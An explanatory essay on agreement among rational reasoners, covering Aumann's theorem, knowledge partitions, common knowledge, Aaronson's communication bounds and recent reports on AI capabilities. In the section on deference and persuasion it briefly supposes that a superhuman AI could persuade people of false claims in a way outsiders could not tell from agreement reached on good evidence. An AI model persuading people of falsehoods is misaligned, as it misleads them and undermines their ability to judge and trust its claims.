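# Can humans, ideal Bayesian reasoners and superintelligent AI come to agree on hard questions?

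## What would it mean for humans, ideal Bayesians and superintelligent AI to agree?

In 2018 the mathematical physicist Frank Tipler asked, "Can rational beings such as Bayesian robots, humans, super-intelligent AIs ever reach agreement?" He was contributing to the final round of a series in which the website Edge put questions to scientists and writers. For that round, contributors were asked to send a question instead of an answer (Edge 2018), and Tipler sent his without explanation. He may not have thought the three reasoners very different in kind. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, Tipler (2015) had described AIs and "human downloads" (human minds running on computers) as basically the same organism.

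The question matters to philosophers and economists because in 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfectly rational reasoners who start from the same assumptions cannot hold different opinions once each knows the other's opinion, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. Yet in *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Aaronson observes that any two people disagree about something, and that talking it over tends to leave each more convinced of their original view. He adds that the more intelligent the people are, the easier it is to find such a topic. He offers no data for this, only a joke in a footnote, but if he is roughly right, greater intelligence alone will not bring agreement.

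### Credences and Bayes' rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes an approach that replaces plain belief and disbelief with credences, which are degrees of belief in a claim from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In these terms, reasoners agree on a question when their credences in the possible answers are equal or close.

Credences have to be coherent, which means that they obey the laws of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial breaks those laws, because the two add up to more than 1. A bookmaker can exploit this by selling the person two bets. The person should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets pays out, so the person spends $105 to get $100 back, whether or not the claim is true.

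Coherence concerns a single moment. Bayes' rule covers learning. Suppose an astronomer wonders whether a certain distant planet has life (the numbers here are invented). Before she looks, her credence is 0.1. This is her prior, the credence she has before taking some body of evidence into account. Her telescope can detect a particular gas. She thinks it would find the gas with probability 0.8 if the planet had life, and with probability 0.2 if it had none, since volcanoes can produce the gas too. The telescope finds the gas. Her new credence, the posterior, is then

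P(life | gas) = P(gas | life) × P(life) / P(gas) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

Out of a hundred such planets, ten would have life, and eight of those would show the gas. Of the ninety without life, eighteen would also show it. So eight of the twenty-six planets with the gas would have life.

Suppose she has a colleague who trusts the telescope exactly as much as she does but starts from a prior of 0.5. The same calculation takes him to 0.8. Neither has made a mistake and both have seen the same evidence, but the gap between them has grown from 0.40 to 0.49. A second, independent finding of equal strength would move them to about 0.64 and 0.94, which still leaves a gap of about 0.30. So rational people can easily disagree unless something also constrains their priors, and the rules above do not. Subjective Bayesians hold that any coherent prior is permissible.

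### The three reasoners

An ideal Bayesian is an imagined reasoner that nobody can build. It has coherent credences over every possibility and unlimited computation, and it changes those credences only by Bayes' rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists demands that no human meets: credences precise to potentially infinitely many digits, a perfect fit among all of them, and a credence of 1 in every logical truth, which would include theorems nobody has yet proved. Aaronson points out that if it takes 10,000 yes-or-no facts to describe the state of the world, the reasoner needs a prior over 2^10,000 possible states. That number has more than 3,000 digits, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

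The nearest existing things to Tipler's "Bayesian robot" are programs that statisticians write to simulate an idealised Bayesian making a single inference, with a stated list of hypotheses and a given set of data. For anything larger, the ideal Bayesian serves as a standard. Some philosophers defend this standard as a description of how credences ought to fit together that does not oblige anyone to repair every incoherence at once.

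Humans fall short in two ways, the first of which is bias. Aaronson lists obvious reasons why Aumann's theorem doesn't describe people, including that they discard or distort evidence against what they want to believe and that they defend opinions for sport, as high-school debaters do. He also cites a survey in which 94% of professors rated themselves better than their average colleague.

The other shortcoming is slowness, which even a perfectly honest person would have. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity entailed an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He rightly became more confident in his theory without making a new observation. An ideal Bayesian could never gain confidence this way, because it would have seen the consequence as soon as it considered the theory. Einstein was a bounded reasoner, one with limited time, memory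 and computation.

A superintelligence, meaning a possible AI that reasons much better than the best humans in practically every field, would also be a bounded reasoner. None exists yet. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, but even that places it in the future. A superintelligence might hold far more in memory than a person and follow far longer arguments, but a prior over 2^10,000 states would still be out of its reach, so it would have to approximate. The definition doesn't guarantee that its approximations would be free of bias.

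Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that today's AI is progressing fast. The gains are strongest where a computer can check the answer. By contrast, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and the models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Forecasts diverge widely. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligence may come as soon as 2027, while Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI doing much worse on real work than on benchmarks.

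### What a hard question lacks

A question can stay open because someone else holds the relevant evidence, because nobody has it, because answering takes more computation than is available, or because there is no accepted standard for a right answer. The prospects for agreement depend a good deal on which of these reasons applies.

Most people can't see much of the evidence on how fast Anthropic's AI models are improving. METR spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining the company's internal research and concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, with human researchers still in control of the work (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). It thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the published report, and according to METR, it removed most of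 the evidence that METR considered most useful (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Outsiders could in principle come to agree with METR if they saw the same evidence, but for now they can only decide how far to trust it. Even full disclosure might not produce agreement, since METR acknowledges that its own researchers and Anthropic's have doubts about how to interpret the data.

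Nobody has decisive evidence about whether extraterrestrial life exists, an example from Aaronson, and pooling what everyone knows would not settle it. A superintelligence might partly make up for the missing evidence by designing better telescopes or extracting more from old observations than astronomers have. But if the existing data are about as likely with life elsewhere as without it, thinking harder about them will leave a good reasoner roughly where it started. Aaronson's other example, who killed Kennedy, is harder to classify because some living person or closed archive may hold evidence that the rest of the world lacks.

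Settling the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread along the number line, requires no evidence of this sort. If a proof exists, it follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, and they have lacked the computation to find it, counting human thought as computation. Uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

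On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He released no paper, only code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The code is 17 million lines long, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). Independent checks were still under way two days later. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of the file. People still have to confirm that this statement is the Riemann Hypothesis and that the proof relies on no extra assumptions, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains.

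Moral questions are the usual example of a missing standard. Two people can agree on who gains and loses from a policy, and by how much, and still disagree about whether it is just. Another contributor to the same round of Edge, the psychologist Adam Waytz, asked, "Are moral beliefs more like facts or more like preferences?" If they are like facts, some argument or experience ought to count as evidence for them, but if they are like preferences, it is unclear what it would mean for an ideal Bayesian to get one right.

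Aaronson replies that reasoners with the same prior would also assign the same probabilities to every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence, so ambiguity alone would not keep them from agreeing. That seems correct for ambiguity, but it is less convincing when a standard is missing. Two people might assign the same probabilities to each thing a speaker could mean by "just" and still have no way to decide which meaning should guide the policy.

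Many real questions, such as when superintelligence will arrive, lack more than one of these things. Companies keep some of the evidence private. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data because, he writes, the firm has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. More of the evidence does not exist yet. People also do not always mean the same thing by "superintelligence", so two forecasters with identical expectations about the machines could still give different dates.

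### Agreement, accuracy, deference and persuasion

Agreement between reasoners does not show that they are right. Aaronson notes that two agents who both ignored their evidence and answered 1/2 to everything would agree without exchanging any messages. He excludes that case by requiring a good-faith effort at Bayesian reasoning, but when he counts the messages needed for agreement, he treats whether the agents' estimates match reality as irrelevant. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what circumstances the estimate that two parties settle on is also approximately correct.

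How right a credence is depends on how close it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if the claim is false. A credence in a single unsettled claim can't be scored yet. Over many settled claims, we can at least check calibration, which is how closely stated credences match how often the claims turn out true. Of all the things to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a credence of 0.7, about 70% happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. One who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day is well calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

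Deference means adopting another reasoner's credence because it is theirs, without checking the grounds. Someone who became confident in Alpöge's proof because he is a serious number theorist would be deferring to him, while someone who ran the Lean files would be checking the proof, though still trusting the software. Alpöge himself is somewhere in between. He concedes in Hindustan Times that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense", and he relies on the Lean code to settle doubts. Deference can be rational, since a person with good reason to think a source reliable may do better by deferring than by checking badly. But the resulting agreement is only as well founded as the person's reason for trusting the source.

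Unlike someone who defers, a persuaded person has taken in an argument and believes they have their own grounds for the conclusion, though those grounds may be poor. Aaronson's high-school debaters can persuade an audience of whichever side they are assigned. An AI that argued much better than any human could presumably persuade people of a false claim in the same way. An observer who compared only the final credences of the human and the AI could not distinguish the result from agreement reached on good evidence.

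### Agreement in the limit and agreement in time

Many results about agreement concern where reasoners would end up if they kept exchanging information. Aumann's theorem assumes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) describes common knowledge as the limit of an infinite exchange of information. If the world has finitely many possible states, the exchange ends after finitely many rounds. But the bound on the number of rounds depends on the number of states, so it has little practical value when there are 2^10,000 states.

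The parties also can't just share everything they know, because that might take too much communication. Aaronson therefore asks whether the number of messages and computing steps grows at a reasonable rate as the problem gets larger. He doesn't think it is enough to prove that a conversation eventually ends.

How soon agreement must come to be useful depends on the decision at hand. According to Common Dreams, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" to act on AI. A procedure that took a decade to bring legislators and experts to the same credence would be too slow for that decision.

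Mathematicians can wait longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. It will consider a prize only once a solution has been published, at least two years have passed since publication, and the solution is generally accepted, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Two years would still be too short for one person to read the machine-written draft Alpöge describes. It has more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost fourteen years to read at fifty pages a day.

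## Must ideal Bayesians with the same prior agree?

Two ideal Bayesians with the same prior must have equal posteriors for an event once those posteriors are common knowledge, as Aumann showed in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Neither needs to know the evidence behind the other's posterior. The proof is only a few lines long, but it depends on a precise definition of knowledge.

### Knowledge partitions

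Suppose the world is in one of nine states, numbered 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob initially think all nine are equally likely. Alice then learns only which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state. Bob learns only which of the groups {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. Each set of groups is a knowledge partition, which divides the possible states so that a reasoner cannot tell apart the states within a group. Liang (2022) uses this example in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*.

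In this model, a person knows a claim if it holds in every state of the group they are in. Say the true state is 1. Alice and Bob both know that the state is below 5. Alice also knows that Bob knows it, because his group would be the same in states 2 and 3. But Bob doesn't know that Alice knows that he knows it. The state could be 4 for all he knows, in which case Alice would be in {4, 5, 6} and would think he might be in {5, 6, 7, 8}. So the claim is not common knowledge, even though both know it.

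The levels of "she knows that he knows" never end, so we can't check them one at a time. Liang's shortcut is to imagine an ant standing on the true state. The ant can walk between any two states that are in the same group for Alice or in the same group for Bob, and it can take any number of steps. A claim is common knowledge if it holds in every state the ant can reach. From state 1 the ant can get to 4 through Bob's group, to 5 through Alice's, to 7 through Bob's and to 9 through Alice's. It can reach all nine states, so before Alice and Bob talk, they have no common knowledge about the state beyond what they started with.

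### Why common knowledge forces agreement

Let S be the set of states the ant can reach, and suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's credence in some event A is p and that Bob's is q.

S consists of whole groups of Alice's, because an ant that reaches one state in a group can walk to the rest of the group. In every one of those groups her credence must be p, or the ant could reach a state in which she had a different credence. So for each group G of hers inside S,

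P(A and G) = p × P(G).

Adding up these equations over all her groups in S gives P(A and S) = p × P(S), so p is the probability of A given S. S also consists of whole groups of Bob's, and the same sum over his groups shows that q is also the probability of A given S. Therefore p = q.

Average marks in a school work the same way. If the average mark is 60 in every class, the school's average is 60, so sorting the same pupils into sports teams can't produce an average of 70 in every team.

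The argument works for any finite number of people, and Liang gives a version for estimates of quantities as well as for credences in events. But it requires common knowledge, and it isn't enough for each person to know the other's credence. Another of Liang's examples has four equally likely states. Alice's groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, the event is that the state is 1 or 4, and the true state is 2. Alice's credence is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's credence, so they know they disagree, and neither has made a mistake. Their credences aren't common knowledge because Bob doesn't know that Alice knows his. He can't rule out state 3, in which she couldn't tell whether his credence was 1/3 or 1.

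Alice and Bob come to agree once they announce their probabilities, even though each already knew the other's. When Bob says 1/3, he publicly rules out state 4. If Alice had known only that the state was 3 or 4, she would now know it was 3 and lower her probability to 0. She says 1/2 instead, so Bob can rule out state 3 and raise his probability to 1/2.

### How a conversation gets there

When John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis came across Aumann's paper in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe the result. As they recount in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved in 1982 that if there are finitely many states, two people with a common prior who keep telling each other their credences must eventually agree, even if they never mention their evidence.

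In the nine-state example, suppose the event is that the state is 3 or 4, and the true state is again 1. Liang has both people speak at once in each round, but the reasoning is easier to follow if they take turns.

1. Alice is in {1, 2, 3}, and the event holds in one of these three states, so she says 1/3. She would also have said 1/3 in {4, 5, 6}, but in {7, 8, 9} she would have said 0. Her announcement rules out 7, 8 and 9.
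2. Bob is in {1, 2, 3, 4} and says 1/2. If he had been in {5, 6, 7, 8}, Alice's announcement would have left him with 5 and 6, and he would have said 0. So his announcement rules out 5 and 6.
3. Alice says 1/3 again. If she had been in {4, 5, 6}, Bob's answer would have left her with state 4 alone, and she would have said 1. Her second 1/3 therefore rules out 4.
4. Bob's remaining states are 1, 2 and 3, and he says 1/3.

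Bob changed his mind because Alice repeated herself, which she could not have done in state 4. An eavesdropper, though, might think that she simply refused to budge until he gave in. The set of states that the ant can reach has shrunk from nine to six, then to four, then to three.

A conversation like this has to end because any announcement that teaches the listener something splits at least one of the listener's groups. Ideal Bayesians don't forget, so groups never merge, and a finite set of states allows only finitely many splits. According to Liang, the number of steps is always smaller than the number of Alice's groups plus the number of Bob's.

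When Alice states her number, Bob works out what she could have seen that would lead her to say it, and updates on that. He doesn't move towards her number as a concession, as he might if they were haggling. *Review We Can’t Disagree Forever*, a forum essay on the 1982 paper, draws this contrast and suggests that people who revise their numbers in any other way are not reaching agreement in Aumann's sense, even if they end up with the same number.

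### Disagreement that nobody can foresee

Ideal Bayesians never expect new evidence to push their credence in a particular direction. As Liang remarks, anyone who expects more information to change their mind should have changed it already. The astronomer with a prior of 0.1 for life on her planet gave her telescope a 0.26 probability of finding the gas, which would raise her credence to about 0.31, and a 0.74 probability of finding none, which would lower it to about 0.03. The average of these two credences, weighted by their probabilities, is her prior of 0.1. Mathematicians call this the martingale property.

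Aaronson credits Robin Hanson with extending the idea to other people's credences. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. Aaronson says she should expect her reply to move Bob, on average, to 90%, whereas anyone used to human conversation might guess 10% or 15%. Bob may know things that leave him at 85% or 95%, but Alice can't predict in which direction he will differ from her.

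Across all the states in which Alice would say 90%, the probability of the event is 90%. Once Bob has heard her, he knows the true state is one of these, and his own evidence narrows it to one part of that set. Dividing the set into parts doesn't change its average, so Bob's possible replies, weighted by their probabilities, must average to 90%.

This average runs over every state in which Alice would have said 90%. Her private evidence may rule out some of those states, so Aaronson's description of the average as Alice's own expectation is a little too strong. In the nine-state dialogue, Alice opens with 1/3 while knowing that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and Bob would reply 1/2 in all of those states. She can therefore foresee that his estimate will be higher than hers. An onlooker who has heard only her announcement can't foresee this, because six states remain, and Bob would reply 1/2 in four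 of them and 0 in the other two, which averages to 1/3. An onlooker can never predict the direction of the next disagreement from the public statements alone, although a speaker with private evidence might.

Even with that correction, the result is far from how people argue. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, a talk to high-school students, Aaronson (2015) imagines a friend who states a liberal opinion, hears a more conservative one, and replies with a revised view. Everybody would bet that the revised view is still more liberal than the opinion the friend just heard. If the two were Bayesians with a common prior, an onlooker could not make that bet with any confidence. Their disagreement would follow an unbiased random walk until it ended, and Aaronson observes that hardly any disagreement in history has looked like that.

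It is much harder to show that a particular pair of people is irrational. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that any finite sequence of announced credences could open a perfectly rational dialogue, provided that whenever one party announces 0 or 1, the other agrees at once. Two people could both say 1/4 for several rounds and then both jump to 3/4. An expert could keep saying 3/4 while a pupil says 1/4 twice and then switches to 3/4. The proof constructs a set of states and a prior to fit each transcript, so it shows that such a transcript can't rule out rationality, but not that rationality is a likely explanation for a heated argument. Many conversations would provide better evidence, because one could check whether people who say 90% regularly hear 15% in reply.

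### Agreeing without finding the answer

Ideal Bayesians can agree on a probability and still not know an answer that their combined evidence would settle. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a different fair coin land, and each announces the probability that the two coins match. Whatever Alice sees, Bob's coin has an even chance of being the same, so she says 1/2. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. Neither learns anything about the other's coin from these announcements, so they could go on saying 1/2 forever. If either of them said whether their own coin had landed heads or tails, the other would know whether the coins match.

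How often this happens is less clear. According to *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, the 1982 paper proved that such cases exist but are in some sense rare, because they depend on an exact balance. If each coin landed heads 51% of the time, Alice would say 0.51 after seeing heads and 0.49 after seeing tails, so Bob could infer her coin and know whether the coins matched. But this requires Alice to report her credence to two decimal places and Bob to know the bias exactly. People who round to "about even" would still reveal nothing about their coins. The essay sensibly concludes that humans who want to reach agreement will usually have to share their actual observations.

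The same essay gives an example in which Bayesians who already agree should keep talking. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Alice and Bob each see one flip, chosen at random, without knowing which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both have a credence of 90% that the coin favours heads. When Alice announces her credence, Bob learns that she also saw heads, though possibly on the same flip. He moves to about 94%, and she then does the same. If they had also told each other which flip they had seen, they would have ended at 90% if it was the same flip, or about 99% if the flips were different. Their shared 94% matches neither figure, but it is the best they can do by sharing only their credences.

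Pooling all the evidence can also move someone away from the truth. In the four-state example, the conversation raised Bob's credence from 1/3 to 1/2, as sharing all the evidence would have done. But the true state was 2, so the claim was false, and his credence was closer to the truth before Alice spoke.

### When agreement implies accuracy

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, found a condition under which close agreement does guarantee an accurate estimate, meaning one close to what the two parties would believe if they shared all their evidence. The paper sometimes calls what they would then believe "the truth", but it can be wrong about the world if the evidence is misleading. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* presents the same result as a chapter.

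Their condition is that the two parties' evidence consists of substitutes, meaning that learning what Alice saw improves an estimate less for someone who already knows what Bob saw. Readings from two thermometers in the same room are usually substitutes. An encrypted message and its key are the opposite, since each is nearly useless without the other. The two coins are like the message and the key. Seeing Alice's coin doesn't help someone who has seen neither coin, but it cuts the expected squared error of Bob's estimate from 1/4 to 0 because he has already seen his own. Two laboratories that each hold one DNA sample are in nearly the same position when asked whether the samples match.

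The evidence must have this property both at the start and after any narrowing down of what Alice and Bob might each have seen, because a conversation could narrow down those possibilities. Frongillo and colleagues call this stronger requirement "rectangle substitutes".

The guarantee then takes the following form. Let a and b be the two final estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let μ be the estimate that the parties would reach with all the evidence. If

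¼ × E[(a − b)²] ≤ ε, then E[(a − μ)²] ≤ 10 × ε^(1/3),

where E stands for the average over all the situations the prior allows. The same bound holds for b.

The proof divides the scale into short intervals. When Alice and Bob nearly agree, their estimates usually fall into the same interval, so Bob would learn little from hearing which interval Alice's estimate is in. Whatever else Alice knows would shift her own estimate only within that interval. Because the evidence consists of substitutes, this extra knowledge can't be worth more to Bob than it is to her, so nothing she knows could move his estimate far.

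The bound is very demanding. To guarantee a typical error of 0.1, ε has to be one billionth, which means the two estimates typically differ by only about 0.00006. Once the typical gap exceeds about 0.06, the error bound is larger than the whole scale and so guarantees nothing. This is a worst-case bound, and ordinary cases may be much better. If the evidence falls short of the condition by a small amount δ, the permitted squared error grows only by δ.

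The condition also ensures that parties who nearly agree stay fairly close, whatever else they say. Aaronson found that, without it, two people can nearly agree for many rounds and then disagree violently in the next.

Squared differences can understate disagreement. If Alice puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and Bob at one in ten billion, the squared difference is tiny, yet they would presumably want to spend very different sums on preventing it. Frongillo and colleagues therefore extended the theorem to a broad family of measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, by which Alice and Bob are far apart.

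### Honesty and knowledge of each other's evidence

Whether rational reasoners should share a prior is a separate dispute, but even those who do need to satisfy several other assumptions. In Aaronson's talk, one of these is honesty, which must also be common knowledge. Alice's second 1/3 in the nine-state dialogue ruled out state 4 only because Bob was sure that she would have said 1 there. If she might have lied, state 4 would still be possible, and he could not have moved all the way to 1/3. Aumann's theorem would still hold, since it concerns the credences people hold, not the ones they announce. But a conversation between possible liars may never make their real credences common knowledge, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

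Each party must also know the other's partition, though not which group the other is in. Bob could interpret "1/3" only because he knew what Alice would have said in each of the nine states. The Game Theory Society's *Special issue of Games and Economic Behavior*, a call for papers marking the theorem's fiftieth anniversary, includes this requirement in its statement of the theorem.

The usual defence is that the assumption loses no generality. If Bob is unsure what Alice can observe, we can split each state into several, one for each thing she might be able to observe, until a full description of the state includes what everybody knows. Aaronson accepts this defence but raises an objection. If Alice's and Bob's brains store n bits each, each of them would seem to need more than n bits to reason about every possible state of both brains. He doesn't resolve this, but notes that only a tiny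 part of anyone's brain is likely to be relevant to a given topic.

For humans the difficulty is practical. The forum essay describes a hypothetical person who hears that someone's credence is now 70% and tries but fails to work out what this implies. A human listening to a superintelligence would presumably usually be in this position, since they would have little idea which observations and arguments might have led it to 70% instead of 60%.

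Agreement does not require the parties to process their evidence perfectly. For example, a person might learn something when a dog barks but nothing when it stays silent. Their knowledge does not form a partition, because when the dog is silent they still think it may have barked. Geanakoplos (1989) worked out exactly which information-processing errors people can make and still be unable to agree to disagree. The condition is weaker than having a partition, and it allows people to overlook a silent dog but not to rule out the true state.

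### Almost common knowledge

Common knowledge looks like the hardest requirement to meet. *Contra Common Knowledge*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that common knowledge never occurs in the real world, though it acknowledges that philosophers still debate this. If the essay is right, Aumann's theorem in its exact form never applies to anyone, and the important question is what happens when people have something close to common knowledge.

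Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game, from 1989, is the standard example of why almost common knowledge may not be enough. In Liang's account, Alice and Bob each choose whether to act or to wait. Most of the time conditions are normal and both should wait. Sometimes there is an opportunity, and then both gain if both act. Someone who acts alone loses more than they could have gained, while someone who waits never loses anything. Only Alice can see whether there is an opportunity. If there is, her computer automatically e-mails Bob's, his computer confirms receipt, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Every message has the same small chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one is lost.

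Assume that Alice waits when conditions are normal. If Bob has received nothing, conditions are probably normal, so he waits. Now suppose there is an opportunity, and Alice sends one message but gets no confirmation. Either her message or Bob's reply got lost. Her message is slightly more likely to have been lost, because his reply could get lost only if hers had arrived. So Bob has probably received nothing and will wait, and she should wait too. The same reasoning applies to Bob if his first confirmation goes unanswered, and then to each later message in turn. With a 1% chance of loss, the computers will send about a hundred messages on average before they stop, and Alice and Bob will still miss the opportunity.

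The effect on beliefs, however, is much smaller. Once one e-mail has reached Bob, he and Alice are both certain that there is an opportunity, so their credences match even though they fail to coordinate their actions.

Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed in 1989 that the possible disagreement grows gradually as common knowledge weakens. They replaced common knowledge with common p-belief, in which everyone has a credence of at least p in some claim, everyone has a credence of at least p that everyone does, and so on without end. If two people with the same prior have common p-belief in what their posteriors are, those posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p), which is 0.02 when p is 0.99 and 0.2 when p is 0.9. The proof follows Aumann's. Each person's credence is still the average over a set made of whole groups. The two sets are no longer identical, but they consist mostly of the same states,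 so each person's average is within 1 − p of the average over the states in both sets.

In the e-mail game, common p-belief that there is an opportunity never reaches p = 1/2, however many messages arrive. Whoever is waiting for a confirmation always thinks it slightly more likely than not that their last message got lost. Talking face to face works much better, because if Alice states her credence across a table, she and Bob can both be nearly certain that he heard her, and nearly certain that the other is nearly certain. They don't have to work through the levels of belief one by one, which helps because Aaronson says that real people lose track after three or four.

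## How much communication and computation does agreement need?

The limit Liang gives for a conversation between Alice and Bob is the number of groups in her partition plus the number in his, which can be enormous. If each knows thirty yes-or-no facts that the other doesn't, each partition can have 2^30 groups, and the limit is about two billion steps. They could instead tell each other all sixty facts, but people who disagree about capitalism or quantum mechanics would need a lifetime to do the same. When Aaronson began studying the problem, he expected the length of such conversations to explain how honest, rational people could go on disagreeing, but he ended up proving nearly the opposite.

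### Why the bound ignores how much people know

Aaronson used a less strict definition of agreement, in which two people (ε, δ)-agree if their estimates are within ε of each other, except with probability at most δ. He proved that two ideal Bayesians with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates will (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is at most 1,000 messages, however much each of them knows.

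The proof uses a score, calculated after each message by squaring the estimate of the person who has just heard it and averaging the result over all the states the prior allows. Suppose Alice announces 0.5, and Bob's own evidence then takes him to either 0.4 or 0.6, with equal probability. His possible estimates average to 0.5, as they must, but their squares average to 0.26, whereas the square of Alice's estimate is 0.25. The score has risen by 0.01, which is the square of the 0.1 gap between their estimates.

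The same thing happens with every message. As long as the two are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each message raises the score by more than δε². The score can't go above 1, because no estimate does, so there is room for at most 1/(δε²) such messages. (The room is really no more than 1/4. If the event has prior probability P, the score starts at P² or higher and never passes P. So 250 messages are enough for ε = δ = 0.1.)

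The bound on how much communication Alice and Bob need doesn't depend on how much they know. People who know more have more ways to surprise each other, but every surprise large enough to matter counts toward a fixed limit.

This is unusual in computer science. If two people each hold n bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and some number depends on both sets of bits in a random way, they generally have to exchange about n bits to estimate it even to within 1/10. Agreement takes less communication because nobody has to find the right number. The two people who each saw one coin agreed immediately that the chance of a match was 1/2, without learning whether the coins matched.

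Alice and Bob can reach agreement with short messages, even though an exact estimate could have endless decimal places. Aaronson imagines an onlooker, Charlie, who hears everything but has no evidence of his own, so Alice and Bob can both work out his estimate. Each message is then just "high" if the sender's estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. The number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²). The constant in the proof is 3,072, which would mean about three million messages for ε = δ = 0.1, but Aaronson did not try to reduce it.

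Larger groups can also reach agreement. If N people talk only to their neighbours in a network, they need on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages, where d is the largest number of links separating any two of them. A long chain of people therefore needs many more messages than the same people all linked to one central person.

Aaronson thinks the world would be very different if people could reach even loose agreement. In his example, any two people could talk for an hour and, with probability at least 3/4, bring their estimates of the chance that unchecked global warming will raise the sea by at least 30 centimetres by 2100 within 1/4 of each other. His bound for this case is 64 messages, or about one a minute.

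### Stubborn conversations and unlikely worlds

Some conversations come close to the limit. In an example of Aaronson's, Alice and Bob hold alternate coins in a long row. Each pair of neighbouring coins makes some event slightly more likely if they match and slightly less likely if they don't. When Alice first announces her estimate, she reveals her first coin. Bob compares it with his own first coin, which moves his estimate away from hers. When he announces his new estimate, he reveals that coin, and she compares it with her second one. Their estimates stay equally far apart until the coins run out.

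Alice and Bob would do better to send one message each. Alice lists her first few coins, replacing more and more of them with random guesses as the list goes on, and Bob does the same. For δ = 1/2, about eleven coins each are enough, however small ε is. The last entries carry almost no information, so they can't leave the two estimates far apart. Garbling the evidence helps because Alice and Bob only want to agree. Anyone who wanted the best possible estimate would ask to see all the coins.

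The "probability at least 1 − δ" in these results is calculated from the prior that Alice and Bob share. If the world is in a state that their prior treats as very unlikely, they have no guarantee of agreeing quickly. Aaronson says the theorem shows that both people enter the conversation expecting to agree, which he notes is very different from a real argument. He conjectures that in some cases a guarantee covering every possible state would require a number of bits proportional to n. If he is right, the amount people know does affect how much they may need to communicate when the world is in a state they considered very unlikely.

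### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

A short conversation is useless if it takes billions of years to work out what to say. An ideal Bayesian considers every possible state, and if each state is described by n bits, there may be 2^n of them. Aaronson assumes less of his bounded reasoners. They can work out the answer to the question in any fully described state, and they can draw random states according to their probability, given either their own evidence or evidence the other person might have.

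Both abilities seem reasonable to assume for a question like whether it will rain tomorrow. They are much less reasonable to assume for the Riemann Hypothesis, because its answer is the same in every state and the only difficulty is working it out. A human also probably couldn't imagine what a superintelligence would believe after seeing some evidence.

Alice makes her opening estimate by imagining K states that fit her evidence and averaging the answers in them. Bob then has to work out in which states she would have given that estimate. For each state he imagines, he also imagines K states that she would consider possible if it were the true one, and averages the answers in those. Interpreting his reply is harder, because Alice has to imagine him imagining her. So before the conversation starts, each of them prepares a tree of imagined states, with one level per message and K branches at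 each point. When a message arrives, they give less weight to the branches in which it would have been unlikely.

Sampling gives only approximate estimates, which is a problem if a tiny difference changes what someone should say. Suppose Alice must say "high" if her estimate is above 0.5, and her exact estimate is 0.5000001. She would need a huge number of samples to find out which side of 0.5 she was on. In Aaronson's solution, everyone, including ideal Bayesians, adds a little random noise, at most ε/40, to the number they announce. A slightly wrong estimate then produces almost the same distribution of announcements as the exact one. The noise at most doubles the bound on the number of messages, to 2/(δε²).

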